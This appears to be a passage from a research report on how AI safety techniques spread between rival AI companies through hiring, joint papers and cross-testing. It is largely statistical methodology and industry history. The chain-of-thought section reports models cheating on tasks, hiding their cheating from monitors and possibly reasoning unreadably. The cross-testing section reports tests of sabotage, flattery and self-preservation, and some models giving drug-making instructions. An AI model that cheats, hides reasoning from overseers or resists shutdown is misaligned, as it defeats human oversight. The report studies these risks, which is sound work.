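These choices suit a study of the whole economy but would hide many moves that matter for safety techniques. The network includes only listed firms, which leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic. It merges subsidiaries into their parents, so a move between DeepMind and Google Brain would not count even before the two combined. It also leaves out moves between regions and stops in 2022 because coverage of later moves is worse. The job title "member of technical staff", common at AI companies, matches none of the 213 terms, so a researcher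 with that title and no description would count as a non-AI worker.

In *AI Spillover is Different*, Wang, Feng and Sun (2025) used 460 million records from the same supplier. They linked two firms if one had hired at least one AI worker from the other in the past five years. They removed false matches, such as the "ai" in the French "j'ai" and "CV" meaning curriculum vitae instead of computer vision. This cut 135,550 employee records, or about 9.5% of the sample. Only the hiring firm has to be publicly listed, so their network could include a move from OpenAI to Meta but not one from Meta to OpenAI.

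Wang and colleagues then calculate how much AI expertise each firm could have gained by hiring. They take the share of AI workers at each firm it hired from and average these shares, weighted by the number of hires from each. A similar calculation could measure exposure to a safety technique. If six of a company's ten new researchers came from companies that already used the technique, its exposure would be 0.6. But this counts every researcher from OpenAI as knowing preference learning. With only a few companies to study, a better method is to read the papers of each person who moved and count the people who had worked on the technique.

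### Dating an adoption

Adoption dates come from research papers, system cards and company announcements. Whoever compiles them has to decide whether adoption includes experiments or only use in a product, and apply the same rule to every company.

An interval usually describes when a company adopted a technique more accurately than a single date. Anthropic's interval is short, from the company's founding in 2021 to its paper of April 2022. DeepMind's has a clear end, since the company was using the technique by the time of GopherCite, but no clear beginning.

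Secret use is a bigger problem for measurement than late publication, because a company that never mentions a technique looks the same in the records as one that never adopted it. Late publication can still make the company that used a method first look like the imitator. Hiring may also affect what a company discloses. A new researcher who likes to publish could persuade an employer to describe a method it had used for a year, and the company would then appear to have adopted the method soon after the hire.

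### A hazard model of adoption

A hazard model combines the records to estimate the chance that a company adopts a technique in a given month if it has not already done so. The data include one observation per company per month until the company adopts the technique or the study ends. Companies that never adopt it stay in the data, since dropping them would make adoption look faster than it was.

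For a safety technique, the monthly chance *p* might depend on four things:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b*₁ × hires + *b*₂ × joint papers + *b*₃ × size + *b*₄ × public availability

"Hires" counts researchers recruited from companies that already use the technique, and "joint papers" counts papers written with those companies. Size could be the number of research staff. Public availability could be a score that rises when a paper, then code, then a trained model is released. The analyst chooses the values of *a* and the *b*s that best fit the record of whether each company adopted the technique in each month. A positive *b*₁ means that companies with more such hires tend to adopt sooner, when joint papers, size and public availability are equal.

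In a hypothetical model of adoption, a company might have a 2% chance of adopting a technique each month, with each relevant hire doubling that chance.

| Relevant hires | Monthly chance | Expected wait | Chance of adopting within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 50 months | 22% |
| 1 | 4% | 25 months | 39% |
| 2 | 8% | 12.5 months | 63% |

The expected wait in months is one divided by the monthly chance, if that chance stays constant. Two hires would therefore bring adoption forward by about three years on average. The chance cannot keep doubling with each hire, since six hires would give a monthly chance of 128%. The formula above avoids this by multiplying the odds, *p* / (1 − *p*), instead of the chance. If each hire doubles the odds, two hires give a monthly chance of 7.5% and six give 57%.

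In a real example from medicine, Gao, Melnick and colleagues followed 1,026 clinicians, 227 of whom began giving buprenorphine to emergency patients with opioid use disorder during the study (*Adoption of Emergency Department–Initiated Buprenorphine for Patients With Opioid Use Disorder*, 2023). An "exposure" meant being on a patient's care team when another clinician started the treatment. The rate of adoption was 1.31 times as high after one exposure as after none, 2.85 times as high after five and 3.55 times as high after ten. Exposure seemed to help, but much less than in the invented example, where the rate doubles with each exposure and would be 32 times as high after five.

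Exposure also explained only part of the adoption. Gao and colleagues found that 187 of the 227 adopters had no recorded exposure before they started. The health system where people worked mattered far more, and adoption in one system was 31.5 times as fast as in the slowest. If AI companies are similar, a company's leadership and resources could easily matter more than its hires.

Gao and colleagues could not see who had prescribed buprenorphine before their study began, and research on AI companies has a similar limitation. They repeated the analysis using only exposures from the previous four months, and separately without the earliest and latest adopters, and the pattern held. A study of AI companies could run similar tests by using the earliest and then the latest possible date for each uncertain adoption. Only about half the adopters in the buprenorphine study used the treatment again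 during the study, so a first use is weak evidence of a lasting change.

### Why correlation misleads

Suppose companies tend to adopt preference learning soon after hiring from OpenAI. The hires may still have had nothing to do with it.

One reason is that similar people seek each other out, which sociologists call homophily. Ogburn (2017), in *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data*, imagines two students, Pat and Lee, who become friends because injuries have forced both to give up running. Pat gains weight, and later Lee does too. The injuries explain both the friendship and the weight gain, even though Lee seems to have followed Pat's example. In the same way, a researcher who cares about safety may choose a company whose leaders also care about it, and which would have adopted preference learning without the hire.

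More data of the same kind does not solve this problem. In *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, Shalizi and Thomas (2010) showed that influence and hidden similarity cannot in general be told apart without further assumptions. They ask why Ian might follow his friend Joey off a bridge. Joey's jump is evidence that Joey likes thrills. Because people often befriend others like themselves, it is also evidence that Ian likes thrills, which would make him more likely to jump. Joey's behaviour therefore predicts Ian's even if Ian pays no attention to Joey.

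Adding Ian's own past behaviour to the analysis does not solve this. Measuring the traits that lead people to become friends, or those that lead them to jump, would help. For a company, that might mean finding out how much its leaders cared about safety before the hire. *Ruling out latent homophily in social networks* proposes a test that does not require measuring every hidden trait and uses an inequality inspired by one from quantum physics.

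Techniques may also seem to follow researchers from company X to company Y, but never the other way, even if the researchers didn't carry them. Shalizi and Thomas found similar lopsided patterns in a simulated network where nobody influenced anybody. These patterns can arise when the people who seem to influence others differ systematically from the people who seem to follow. This could happen with AI companies, since large ones differ from the start-ups that recruit from them.

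A shared outside cause can also look like contagion. The best-known case is the antibiotic tetracycline, which spread among doctors in four small Illinois cities in the 1950s. In *Medical Innovation* (1966), Coleman, Katz and Menzel treated this as a social process in which doctors influenced one another. In *Medical Innovation Revisited* (2001), Van den Bulte and Lilien added the drug companies' marketing, which earlier analyses had omitted. Lederle, the first seller, mailed every doctor in the country an average of twice a week during the first year. When doctors named the original influence on their decision, 57% credited salesmen and 7% credited colleagues.

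Van den Bulte and Lilien fitted a monthly hazard model to 121 doctors over 17 months, 105 of whom had adopted the drug by the end. They measured exposure to earlier adopters in four ways. Without marketing in the model, the most exposed doctors had two to three times the odds of adopting, and the effect was statistically significant on all four measures. None of the four contagion effects remained significant after the researchers added the number of advertising pages in three medical magazines, with the effect of past advertising fading by a quarter each month. Lederle's accumulated advertising had grown as more doctors adopted, so leaving it out of the model had made its effect look like contagion between doctors.

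Contagion among doctors is sometimes real, though. *Factors affecting the uptake of new medicines*, a literature review, covers six studies of it, and five found contagion even after controlling for many different factors.

Many events have affected AI companies at about the same time. ChatGPT's release in November 2022, for example, gave all of them a reason to look at preference learning. Suppose that a hire doubles a company's monthly chance of adopting a technique from 2% to 4%, and that a rival's successful product doubles it again to 8% in the same month. An analyst who left the product out of the model would estimate that the hire had quadrupled the chance.

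Two groups can also invent the same technique independently. If one of Böhm and colleagues had recently come from OpenAI, a hazard model would probably have counted their independent work on summaries as a transfer. Incidental details can help distinguish transfer from independent invention, because two groups working on the same problem may well arrive at the same basic method but are unlikely to choose the same odd settings or repeat the same mistake.

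### Timing, placebos and unrelated moves

If hiring spreads a technique, companies should make the hires before they adopt it. *Identification and measurement of social influence and correlation* (Mahdian, Ravikumar and Anagnostopoulos, 2013) describes a test for influence based on the order of events. An analyst measures the correlation between connected users' behaviour, shuffles the times at which they acted, and measures again. If the order mattered, shuffling should change the result. *Influence and Correlation in Social Networks* (Anagnostopoulos, Kumar and Mahdian) presents tests for influence and applies them to the photo-sharing site Flickr. Connected users tended to use similar tags, but the tests gave no reason to attribute this to influence.

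The same test could use companies' adoption dates, but three companies can adopt a technique in only six possible orders, so even a perfect match between hires and adoptions would occur by chance one time in six. A hire that comes before adoption also may not have caused it, because a company that has already decided to use preference learning will naturally recruit someone who knows it. The date of the decision, or at least of the job advertisement, would therefore be more informative than the person's start date.

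A placebo test looks for an effect where there should be none. Shalizi and Thomas describe one, from a study by Elwert and Christakis, that compares a person who might have influenced the subject with someone who is just as similar to the subject but could not have influenced them. If both predict the subject's outcome equally well, similarity is probably the explanation. For a safety technique, the test could compare hires who had worked on it with hires from the same company who had not. Another version checks whether hires from OpenAI seem to speed up the adoption of methods that OpenAI never used. If they do, the analysis is probably detecting something else, such as a growing research budget.

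The strongest check uses moves that happened for reasons unrelated to the technique. Wang and colleagues use differences in how strictly American states enforce non-compete agreements, which stop employees from joining competitors for a time after they leave. Enforcement affects who can move but should have little direct effect on the hiring firm's productivity. In a placebo test, they found that enforcement was related to output at firms that had hired AI workers but not at firms that had hired none.

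This would not work well for the leading AI companies, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, which bans non-competes. Layoffs may be more useful. Wang and colleagues mention that Meta cut more than 600 jobs from its AI division in October 2025, and the timing had nothing to do with other companies' plans for safety techniques. The companies that recruited those researchers still chose whom to hire, so the layoffs would not fully separate the effect of researcher moves from the effect of hiring choices.

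### What ten companies can show

Only about ten companies matter for most of these questions, and only a few safety techniques have well-documented histories. Researchers can therefore compare cases carefully but can't make precise estimates. Even with 227 adopters, Gao and colleagues' estimate for ten exposures had a 95% confidence interval from 1.47 to 8.58. By comparison, preference learning had three well-documented adoptions by 2022.

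Ten companies also provide less information than ten unrelated cases would, since they share staff, ideas and pressures. Ogburn explains this through the effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would be equally informative. If every pair of companies has the same correlation *r*, it is:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

With an invented correlation of 0.3, ten companies provide about as much statistical information as 10 / 3.7, or 2.7, independent companies. The close connections that make these companies interesting to study therefore reduce the statistical evidence their histories provide.

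In a case comparison, researchers look for the evidence each explanation would have left. If a hire brought the technique, that person should have worked on it after arriving, and the new employer's version should share details that the previous employer never published. If the company learned from published work, its researchers will probably cite the paper or use the released code. Contribution lists like those in the Anthropic and Sparrow papers help show what a new hire worked on.

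## Joint papers and joint tests between competing companies

Since the 2017 paper, AI safety has grown from a few research groups into a field with thousands of authors, and several researchers have mapped who writes with whom. Their maps show that the companies publish a great deal, and that many of their links to the rest of the field come through universities, fellowship programmes and people who change jobs. The papers and tests that companies have produced together since 2025 are better evidence of direct work between rivals than these maps are.

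### A network of 200 safety papers

A group of social science PhD students built a coauthorship network from 200 AI safety papers published between 2015 and 2025. The papers have 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. More than 95% of the authors belong to one connected component, so a chain of shared papers links any two of them. This is a fairly weak condition, because a paper with 60 authors connects all 60 at once, and if just one of them also wrote a paper with another team, that team is connected too. Know-how may never have passed along most of these chains.

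Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind were the three institutions that produced the most papers. But they ranked far below elite universities on eigenvector centrality, a score that is high for institutions linked to other well-connected institutions. The students concluded that the companies are insular. They also found that institutions of the same type were barely more likely to work together than chance would predict, so companies don't seem to write mainly with one another.

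Researchers with more than one affiliation across their papers make up less than 10% of authors in this network, but more than 60% of those above the 75th percentile for betweenness centrality, which measures how often a person lies on the shortest paths between others. Most of these researchers had changed jobs in mid-career.

These figures can both be right, although they seem to contradict each other. A quarter of 1,815 is about 454, and 60% of 454 is 272, or 15% of all the authors. But anyone with a single paper has a betweenness score of zero, because that paper already links all of that person's coauthors directly to one another. If more than three-quarters of the authors score zero, the 75th percentile is also zero, and fewer than a quarter of the authors score above it. Based on the percentages, that group can contain at most about 300 people.

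Part of the finding therefore follows from how many papers each person wrote. An author needs at least two papers to score above zero, and usually at least two to show two employers. Prolific authors would fill the top group even if changing jobs made no difference to anyone's position. A fairer test would compare people who moved with people who stayed and wrote the same number of papers.

The students asked for criticism, and most of what they got concerned their choice of papers. One reader thought 200 papers were too few, since the fellowship programme MATS alone had contributed to about 185. This reader guessed that adding the papers listed by MATS and similar programmes would bring the total to between 400 and 500. Fellowships borrow mentors from other institutions, so leaving them out might also explain why universities looked so central. Another reader objected that the collection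 reflects what a few online communities and reading lists treat as canonical, and suggested adding citations.

The students agreed that a larger collection would be an important check and said they planned one. They had considered selecting papers by keyword, but worried that this would give a distorted picture of a fragmented field. They also agreed that work done with a company mentor might appear under a fellow's university, and promised to look at how common this was. They did not change their position on citations, because a citation can mean many things, whereas coauthors have publicly acknowledged working together, and they wanted to study collaboration rather than influence.

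The missing fellowship papers matter most for studying how techniques spread between companies. A canon favours famous papers, including long company reports with only company authors. Including smaller papers by fellows and their mentors would probably make the companies look less insular.

### Papers that companies join but do not lead

A much larger count supports this. Its compilers used a language model to classify 55,794 papers by title and abstract, covering three leading machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) from 2019 onwards. The model classified 2,328 of them as AI safety papers. The compilers then searched the full texts of about 2,300 of these for known safety organisations and judged which organisation had led each paper.

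Google DeepMind researchers appear on 107 of the papers. The company led 42 of these, and others led the remaining 65, about 60%. OpenAI researchers appear on 74 papers and Anthropic researchers on 51.

Mentoring explains some of this gap. A company researcher might advise a student or fellow for several months and then appear as one author among five. Some of the gap also comes from ordinary collaborations with universities, and probably from interns who finished a paper after returning to their studies. Mentors usually have more experience than their students, so most of the know-how in a mentored project should flow out of the company. In other collaborations it could flow either way.

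The counting rule also widened the gap. The compilers counted a company as the leader only if its authors led the paper, but they were more generous to non-profit organisations. They credited Mila, a research institute in Montreal, with some papers that its members had only coauthored or mentored, and did not do the same for Google DeepMind or Anthropic.

The finding that companies are insular and the finding that they have many outside coauthors are probably both accurate, but for different kinds of work. Outsiders rarely appear as coauthors on the reports that companies publish themselves, and conference proceedings leave out most of these reports. Neither study shows how often competing companies write papers together. For example, all 107 of Google DeepMind's papers could have university coauthors without any having a coauthor from OpenAI.

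### The divide between safety and ethics

The field is divided by subject as well as by company. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) studied the separation between AI safety, which they associate with deceptive behaviour, control and catastrophic risk, and AI ethics, which concentrates on bias, fairness and present harms. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and a language model to narrow these to 6,442 on one subject or the other.

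Roytburg and Miller report that 83.1% of the collaborations they counted were within safety or within ethics. If researchers chose coauthors without regard to subject, about half would be. However, the 83.1% figure appears to leave out every link to an author who works on both subjects, and such authors make up 51% of the network. Roytburg and Miller also give separate rates for safety (73.5%) and ethics (68.2%), and the three numbers fit together exactly if those links are ignored. The divide is real for specialists, but many of the people who publish repeatedly work on both subjects.

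A few people also seem to connect the two communities. The 1% of authors with the most links lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random, the same people still lay on 52.9% of the paths. Most of this concentration therefore comes from the shape of coauthorship networks, in which a small number of prolific authors lie between almost any two groups. The position of the bridging authors in the network of 200 papers may have the same explanation.

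Roytburg and Miller did not sort authors by employer, and they excluded preprints. Their results still suggest that working on the same subject strongly influences who collaborates with whom, so a company's safety team may well have closer ties to a rival's safety team than to its own company's ethics researchers.

### Fellowships as links between companies

Fellowships can connect two companies whose employees have never written a paper together. Suppose a researcher at company A mentors a fellow through MATS, they publish a paper, and company B then hires the fellow. The fellow now lies on a path between researchers at A and B in a network of people, but a network of institutions has no link between the two companies, because links are usually weighted by counting only employers listed on the same paper.

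MATS is large enough for this to matter. It led 48 safety papers in the conference count, more than any company, although the compilers credited fellowships even when authors mentioned them only in the acknowledgements.

A fellow who meets a mentor regularly for months has the kind of contact Collins found necessary for building lasers. The fellow can learn which problems are worth attempting, how to tell when an experiment has gone wrong, and what the mentor has tried without success. But a fellow who works outside the company is unlikely to see its private code or its training data. Fellowships should therefore spread research skills better than details of how a company trains its products. They probably suit interpretability and testing, which people can practise on public models, better than large-scale preference learning.

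To measure this route, someone would have to record each fellow's mentor, the mentor's employer at the time, and the fellow's next job. Counting the fellows who go on to work in AI safety would not be enough, because a fellow who joins the mentor's company creates no link between rivals.

Some fellowships lead to joint work. According to Anthropic, participants in its fellowship led a study with researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up founded by former OpenAI employees. They generated more than 300,000 scenarios in which a model has to choose between competing principles, and tried them on models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Even models from the same company often responded very differently. The team used these disagreements to find contradictions and ambiguities in a model specification, the document that sets out how a developer's models should behave. Anyone who worked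 on the project would have learned how to build such scenarios and how to use models' answers to find badly written rules.

### The chain-of-thought paper of July 2025

The best-known recent paper by researchers from competing companies is about reading what models write before they answer. Many current models first work through a problem in ordinary language, in text called the chain of thought. A developer can have another model read this text and flag signs of misbehaviour. This works more often than one might expect, because models have sometimes written "Let's hack" before cheating on a task. Monitorability is how well a reader can detect misbehaviour from the chain of thought.

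*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why the method works. First, a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, passes each word through a fixed number of layers, so it has to use the written text as working memory for a long series of reasoning steps. Second, models often reason aloud even when they could manage without it.

Either could disappear. Korbak and colleagues named four dangers:

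- Heavier training that rewards only correct answers may let the text drift away from readable English.
- Training the reasoning itself to look good may make it a less accurate record of how the model reached its decision.
- Training only the final answers to look good may have a similar effect, because the same weights produce both.
- New designs may let models reason internally without writing anything down.

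The third danger is that preference learning could weaken another safety technique, because a reward model that scores only the answers could still affect the reasoning behind them.

#### Who signed it, and what they asked

The paper has 41 authors. Eleven worked at Google DeepMind, six at OpenAI and five at Anthropic, while Meta, Amazon, Scale AI and the start-up Magic had one each. Another six worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and the rest at non-profits and universities. Two had co-written early joint papers on preference learning: Shane Legg, still at DeepMind, and Geoffrey Irving, by then at the UK institute. Four other researchers endorsed the paper, including Samuel Bowman of Anthropic and John Schulman of Thinking Machines.

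According to a note on the title page, the authors speak for themselves and not necessarily for their employers. No company had promised anything, but some authors were senior enough for their endorsement to matter, including Jakub Pachocki, who was OpenAI's chief scientist.

Korbak and colleagues asked developers to create good measures of monitorability, publish the results in system cards, and consider those results when deciding whether to train or release a model. A developer might go back to an earlier version of a model if monitorability fell during training, or explain in the system card why it chose a design without readable reasoning. They thought a developer might reasonably accept a slight loss of monitorability if training the reasoning directly made a model much better behaved. They made no recommendation on showing the reasoning to users, because companies that showed it might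 train it to look respectable.

#### What companies have done since

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* came out in October 2025, three months after the July paper, and proposes two scores. Legibility is how easily a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage is how much of the reasoning behind the answer appears in the text. The paper includes the prompt for calculating both, so anyone with a capable model can use it. Its lead author, Scott Emmons, had signed the July paper as a Google DeepMind researcher.

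A year later, *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) used these scores. The four researchers came from Cambridge, Mila and the chip company Qualcomm, and none had signed the July paper. When they trained an open OpenAI model to reason more briefly, which saves money, its combined score on hard science questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. They then rewarded the model for reasoning that helped to predict its answer. This restored 56% of the lost monitorability and kept 80% of the reduction in length. In a separate experiment with a model that had learned to hide its cheating, a monitor's detection rate rose from 1.4% to 37.4%.

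In November, OpenAI published *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), which took up several of the July paper's research questions. The team measured how well models reason without writing and how well they can control their written reasoning. Models that were better at predicting text reasoned better without writing, as did models with some design changes. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase models' control over their written reasoning. These measures are indirect, but OpenAI concluded that models will become harder to monitor as they grow more intelligent.

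The November study also shows how a joint paper and a change of employer can together spread a safety technique. Tomek Korbak, first author of the July paper, had moved from the UK institute to OpenAI and left again by the time the study appeared. Pachocki helped supervise the study. Companies seldom say plainly that they rely on a safety technique, but OpenAI calls monitorability "a core pillar" of its safety cases, the structured arguments that a model is safe enough to train or use.

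But the joint paper probably did not bring the technique to OpenAI, which was more a source than a recipient of work on this subject. Bowen Baker of OpenAI was one of the paper's three senior authors, and its argument draws heavily on research that Baker had already published on monitoring models' reasoning.

OpenAI has also moved in the direction the July paper warned about. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique in the company's forthcoming Astra model improved its performance but would make it reveal less of its thinking. The reported technique, recurrent depth, runs information through some of a model's layers repeatedly, so the model can do more reasoning between one written word and the next. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who had signed the July paper, said that if the report was true, it "may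 be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date" (Hashim, 2026, *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). OpenAI's chief scientist responded that the company was committed to keeping its models' reasoning interpretable (Kahn, 2026, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*).

Two signatories of the same paper took opposite sides in the first big dispute about it. The paper's wording allowed this, because Korbak and colleagues had asked developers to weigh monitorability against other factors, and a company can do that and still choose the less readable design.

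### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own alignment tests on the other's models. The models were already public, but the testers worked with some safeguards switched off, which showed more of how the models themselves behaved. Both companies published their results in late August. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) describes the simulated scenarios, which covered cooperation with misuse, excessive flattery of users, sabotage and attempts at self-preservation.

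*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, which covers Anthropic's half, reports that no model behaved in an extremely misaligned way. OpenAI's o3 did better than Claude Opus 4 on most of the measures. OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini did worse than comparable Claude models, mainly because they were more willing to help with harmful requests. Some gave detailed instructions for making drugs. The exercise is harder to dismiss as marketing because Anthropic ranked a competitor's model above one of its own best.

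Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who had signed the chain-of-thought paper a month earlier, wanted more safety tests of this kind between rival companies. OODA Loop's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* quotes him on the need for the industry to set a standard for safety and collaboration despite "the war for talent, users, and the best products".

The companies came close to a second exercise in 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. The Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻 relayed the proposed terms in *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*. The legally binding agreement would have given each company access to the other's commercial models through the programming interface that customers use, but not to unreleased models. Each would have promised not to keep the other's data. The companies dropped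 the plan after the lawyers had begun work on contracts.

The reason is not public. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026), an article for investors, suggests three possible reasons. A tester learns where a rival's model is weak. The tester could also use the model's answers to train a cheaper imitation. Finally, a company faces much greater legal liability if it releases a model after a rival has warned it in writing about a danger.

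The first two explanations don't fit the reported terms very well. Paying customers could already question the same models, and the promise not to keep data was presumably meant to prevent imitation. Liability is more plausible, especially under a binding contract, though the companies had accepted a similar risk in 2025 when they published each other's failures. One successful exercise and one abandoned plan are too little evidence for Ehsan's conclusion that cross-testing cannot stay voluntary.

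Shortly before these reports, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on steps to address AI safety, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). A month later, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish because they feared exposing trade secrets. If companies are this careful with independent testers, they are unlikely to share information more freely with each other.

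### What a joint paper transfers

Network measures can be badly wrong about how much two companies learn from a joint paper. The institutional weight depends on how many authors each company has. With eleven authors from Google DeepMind and six from OpenAI, the 2025 chain-of-thought paper has a weight of 4.20, more than twice the 1.95 for the 2017 paper. But the companies almost certainly shared more know-how through the 2017 paper, for which a small team built a working system, paid people to judge video clips, and watched some of its training runs fail. For the 2025 paper, 41 authors reviewed existing research and agreed on recommendations, which they could do without seeing one another's code.

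People who run a joint experiment have to settle many small questions that never reach the paper, and they see what doesn't work. By the second joint paper, for instance, OpenAI and DeepMind researchers had both learned that an elaborate way of choosing comparisons was no better than picking them at random. A joint statement, by contrast, conveys little beyond what a careful reader at a third company could get from the published text. Its authors may have discussed unpublished results while drafting it, but the title page would not show that.

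Statements can still change what companies do. Much of what Korbak and colleagues wanted was restraint, which takes very little know-how. A company can stop rewarding pleasant-looking reasoning as soon as its researchers accept the argument, and they are more likely to accept it when respected people at three rivals have signed. Outsiders can also hold signatories to a public statement. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, pointed out that OpenAI's chief scientist had co-written the paper asking developers to report this kind of change.

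A company learns mainly about its own models from a cross-test. OpenAI learned that some of its models were too willing to help with misuse, and Anthropic learned that a rival's model did better on Anthropic's own tests. How much either company learned about building such tests depends on how fully the other explained them. Even so, a bad result on a rival's test is a good reason to develop a similar one.

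Joint experiments are also useful for only a limited time. The 2017 collaboration gave DeepMind a way to train game-playing programs, but OpenAI had not yet learned how to instruct labellers or keep a language model from drifting into nonsense. DeepMind therefore still took a long time to adopt the method for language models, despite its early start.

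## Researchers who change employers and what they carry

Joint experiments between rival AI companies are rare, but researchers often move from one company to another. Someone who has worked on a safety technique for years brings that experience to the new job. How much this spreads the technique depends on which way people move and how much of their knowledge the new employer can use.

### Where AI researchers are moving

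Zeki Data, a British firm that follows careers through public information, tracked 20,900 people in research and advanced-engineering jobs at ten companies as of August 2026. It left out managers, executives and interns. Nolan (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* how many of these people each company hired for every one who left.

| Company | Hires per departure | Period | Yearly growth in these staff |
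|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 | 2025 | 152% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 | 2025 | 97% |
| Meta | 3 | 2025 | not given |
| Google DeepMind | about 2 | third quarter of 2026 | 27% |

DeepMind's ratio of hires to departures has fallen a great deal since the second quarter of 2023, when it was about 12 to 1. Of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. The other 40% went elsewhere, including some who founded companies.

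Zeki also reported that DeepMind had a net loss of specialists in language models and in models that handle several kinds of data. They made up 19.2% of the people who left and 15.6% of those who joined. This is a loss of share, and the number of these specialists probably did not fall. If DeepMind hired two people for each one who left, it hired about 31 of these specialists for every 19 it lost.

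In data that the venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) published a year earlier, engineers were already eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* that the ratio for DeepMind was almost 11 to 1. Anthropic had kept 80% of the employees it hired over the previous two years, compared with 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta.

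SignalFire's figures for hires per departure are much lower than Zeki's. OODA Loop reports them as 2.68 for Anthropic, 2.18 for OpenAI, 2.07 for Meta and 1.17 for Google. Some of the difference comes from whom each firm counted, since SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (2025) included software and infrastructure engineers generally. But Anthropic's lower figure is hard to reconcile with its growth. A company that grows by 152% in a year while hiring 2.68 people per departure must have departures equal to about 90% of its original staff. At 22 hires per departure, the share is about 7%. If Anthropic's engineers increased at anything like the rate Zeki found, only the higher ratio is consistent with SignalFire's own estimate that the company keeps most of its recruits.

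AI hiring became more concentrated over time, though the leading firms kept changing. In the network Li and colleagues built from employment records, the 10% of firms with the largest inflows received 55.8% of the AI workers who changed employers in 2010 and 73.0% in 2022. For other workers, the share was higher, at about 83%, but hardly changed.

Li and colleagues ranked firms by PageRank, a score that is high for firms that attract workers from other high-scoring firms, and called the top tenth the core. In the United States, 72.6% of core firms in the AI network stayed in the core from one year to the next, compared with 90.5% in the network for other workers. At those rates, about 20% of the AI core would stay for five years in a row, compared with 61% of the other core. The study covers only listed firms, but DeepMind's decline since 2023 fits the pattern. A company that attracts most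 of the talent now may be losing it to others in a few years.

### Few of the people who move work on safety

These figures cover research and engineering staff in general, and safety researchers are a very small part of that group. Olson's Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026) suggested that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* puts the count behind the column at about 373 of more than 11,000 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. Because the share is so small, a company's safety staff could shrink while its total hiring boomed, with little effect on the general ratios.

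Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that about 30 people there had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work, and that only about 16 were left by August 2024. He attributed the departures to "people sort of individually giving up", not to a coordinated protest. OpenAI as a whole was growing fast at the time.

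The estimate comes from one former employee who is critical of the company, and it depends on who counts as safety staff. Mentat puts OpenAI's safety staff at roughly 200 in 2026. The company may have hired many people since 2024, but Kokotajlo was counting only those who worked on long-term risks, and Olson's method is not public. Testing a chatbot for offensive answers and studying how to control a superhuman system are different jobs, so a count that combines them cannot be used to tell whether expertise in a particular technique has moved.

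No public dataset appears to track safety researchers from company to company. The available evidence suggests that they move in the same direction as other AI company staff. *The AI lab revolving door spins ever faster* (Brandom, 2026) described Anthropic as continuing to pull alignment researchers away from OpenAI. Finding out what they took with them requires looking at individual careers.

### What safety researchers took to new jobs

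Jan Leike took his research agenda from OpenAI to Anthropic. After working on preference learning at DeepMind and then OpenAI, he led OpenAI's superalignment team with company co-founder Ilya Sutskever. The team studied how people could control AI systems more capable than themselves. Leike resigned in May 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune (2024) reported that he joined Anthropic later that month to do much the same job.

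In one project, on weak-to-strong generalisation, the OpenAI team trained a strong model on a weaker model's answers and measured how far it outperformed the weaker one. The weak model stood in for people who may one day have to supervise a system smarter than they are. Leike named this among the subjects for his new team at Anthropic. Collin Burns, who had led the OpenAI study, left OpenAI the same year, and he and Leike both co-authored a 2025 Anthropic study of models that learn from labels they produce themselves.

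Anthropic therefore took up the problem, but it didn't need to hire anyone to learn the method, because OpenAI had published the study and its code. Leike's arrival probably mattered more for making the problem a priority, with a team and computing power to work on it.

Researchers also carried interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, from one company to another. Chris Olah led this research at OpenAI, then co-founded Anthropic and built an interpretability team there. Neel Nanda worked on that team before joining Google DeepMind in 2023, where he soon led an interpretability group. In 2024 the group released a large collection of sparse autoencoders for Google's open Gemma 2 models.

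When Nanda left Anthropic, he took with him the wider approach of working out a network's computations piece by piece, and experience of what made such work succeed. He could not have brought sparse autoencoders in finished form, because Anthropic published its first main paper on them in October 2023, more than a year after he left. His group could get that tool from published papers.

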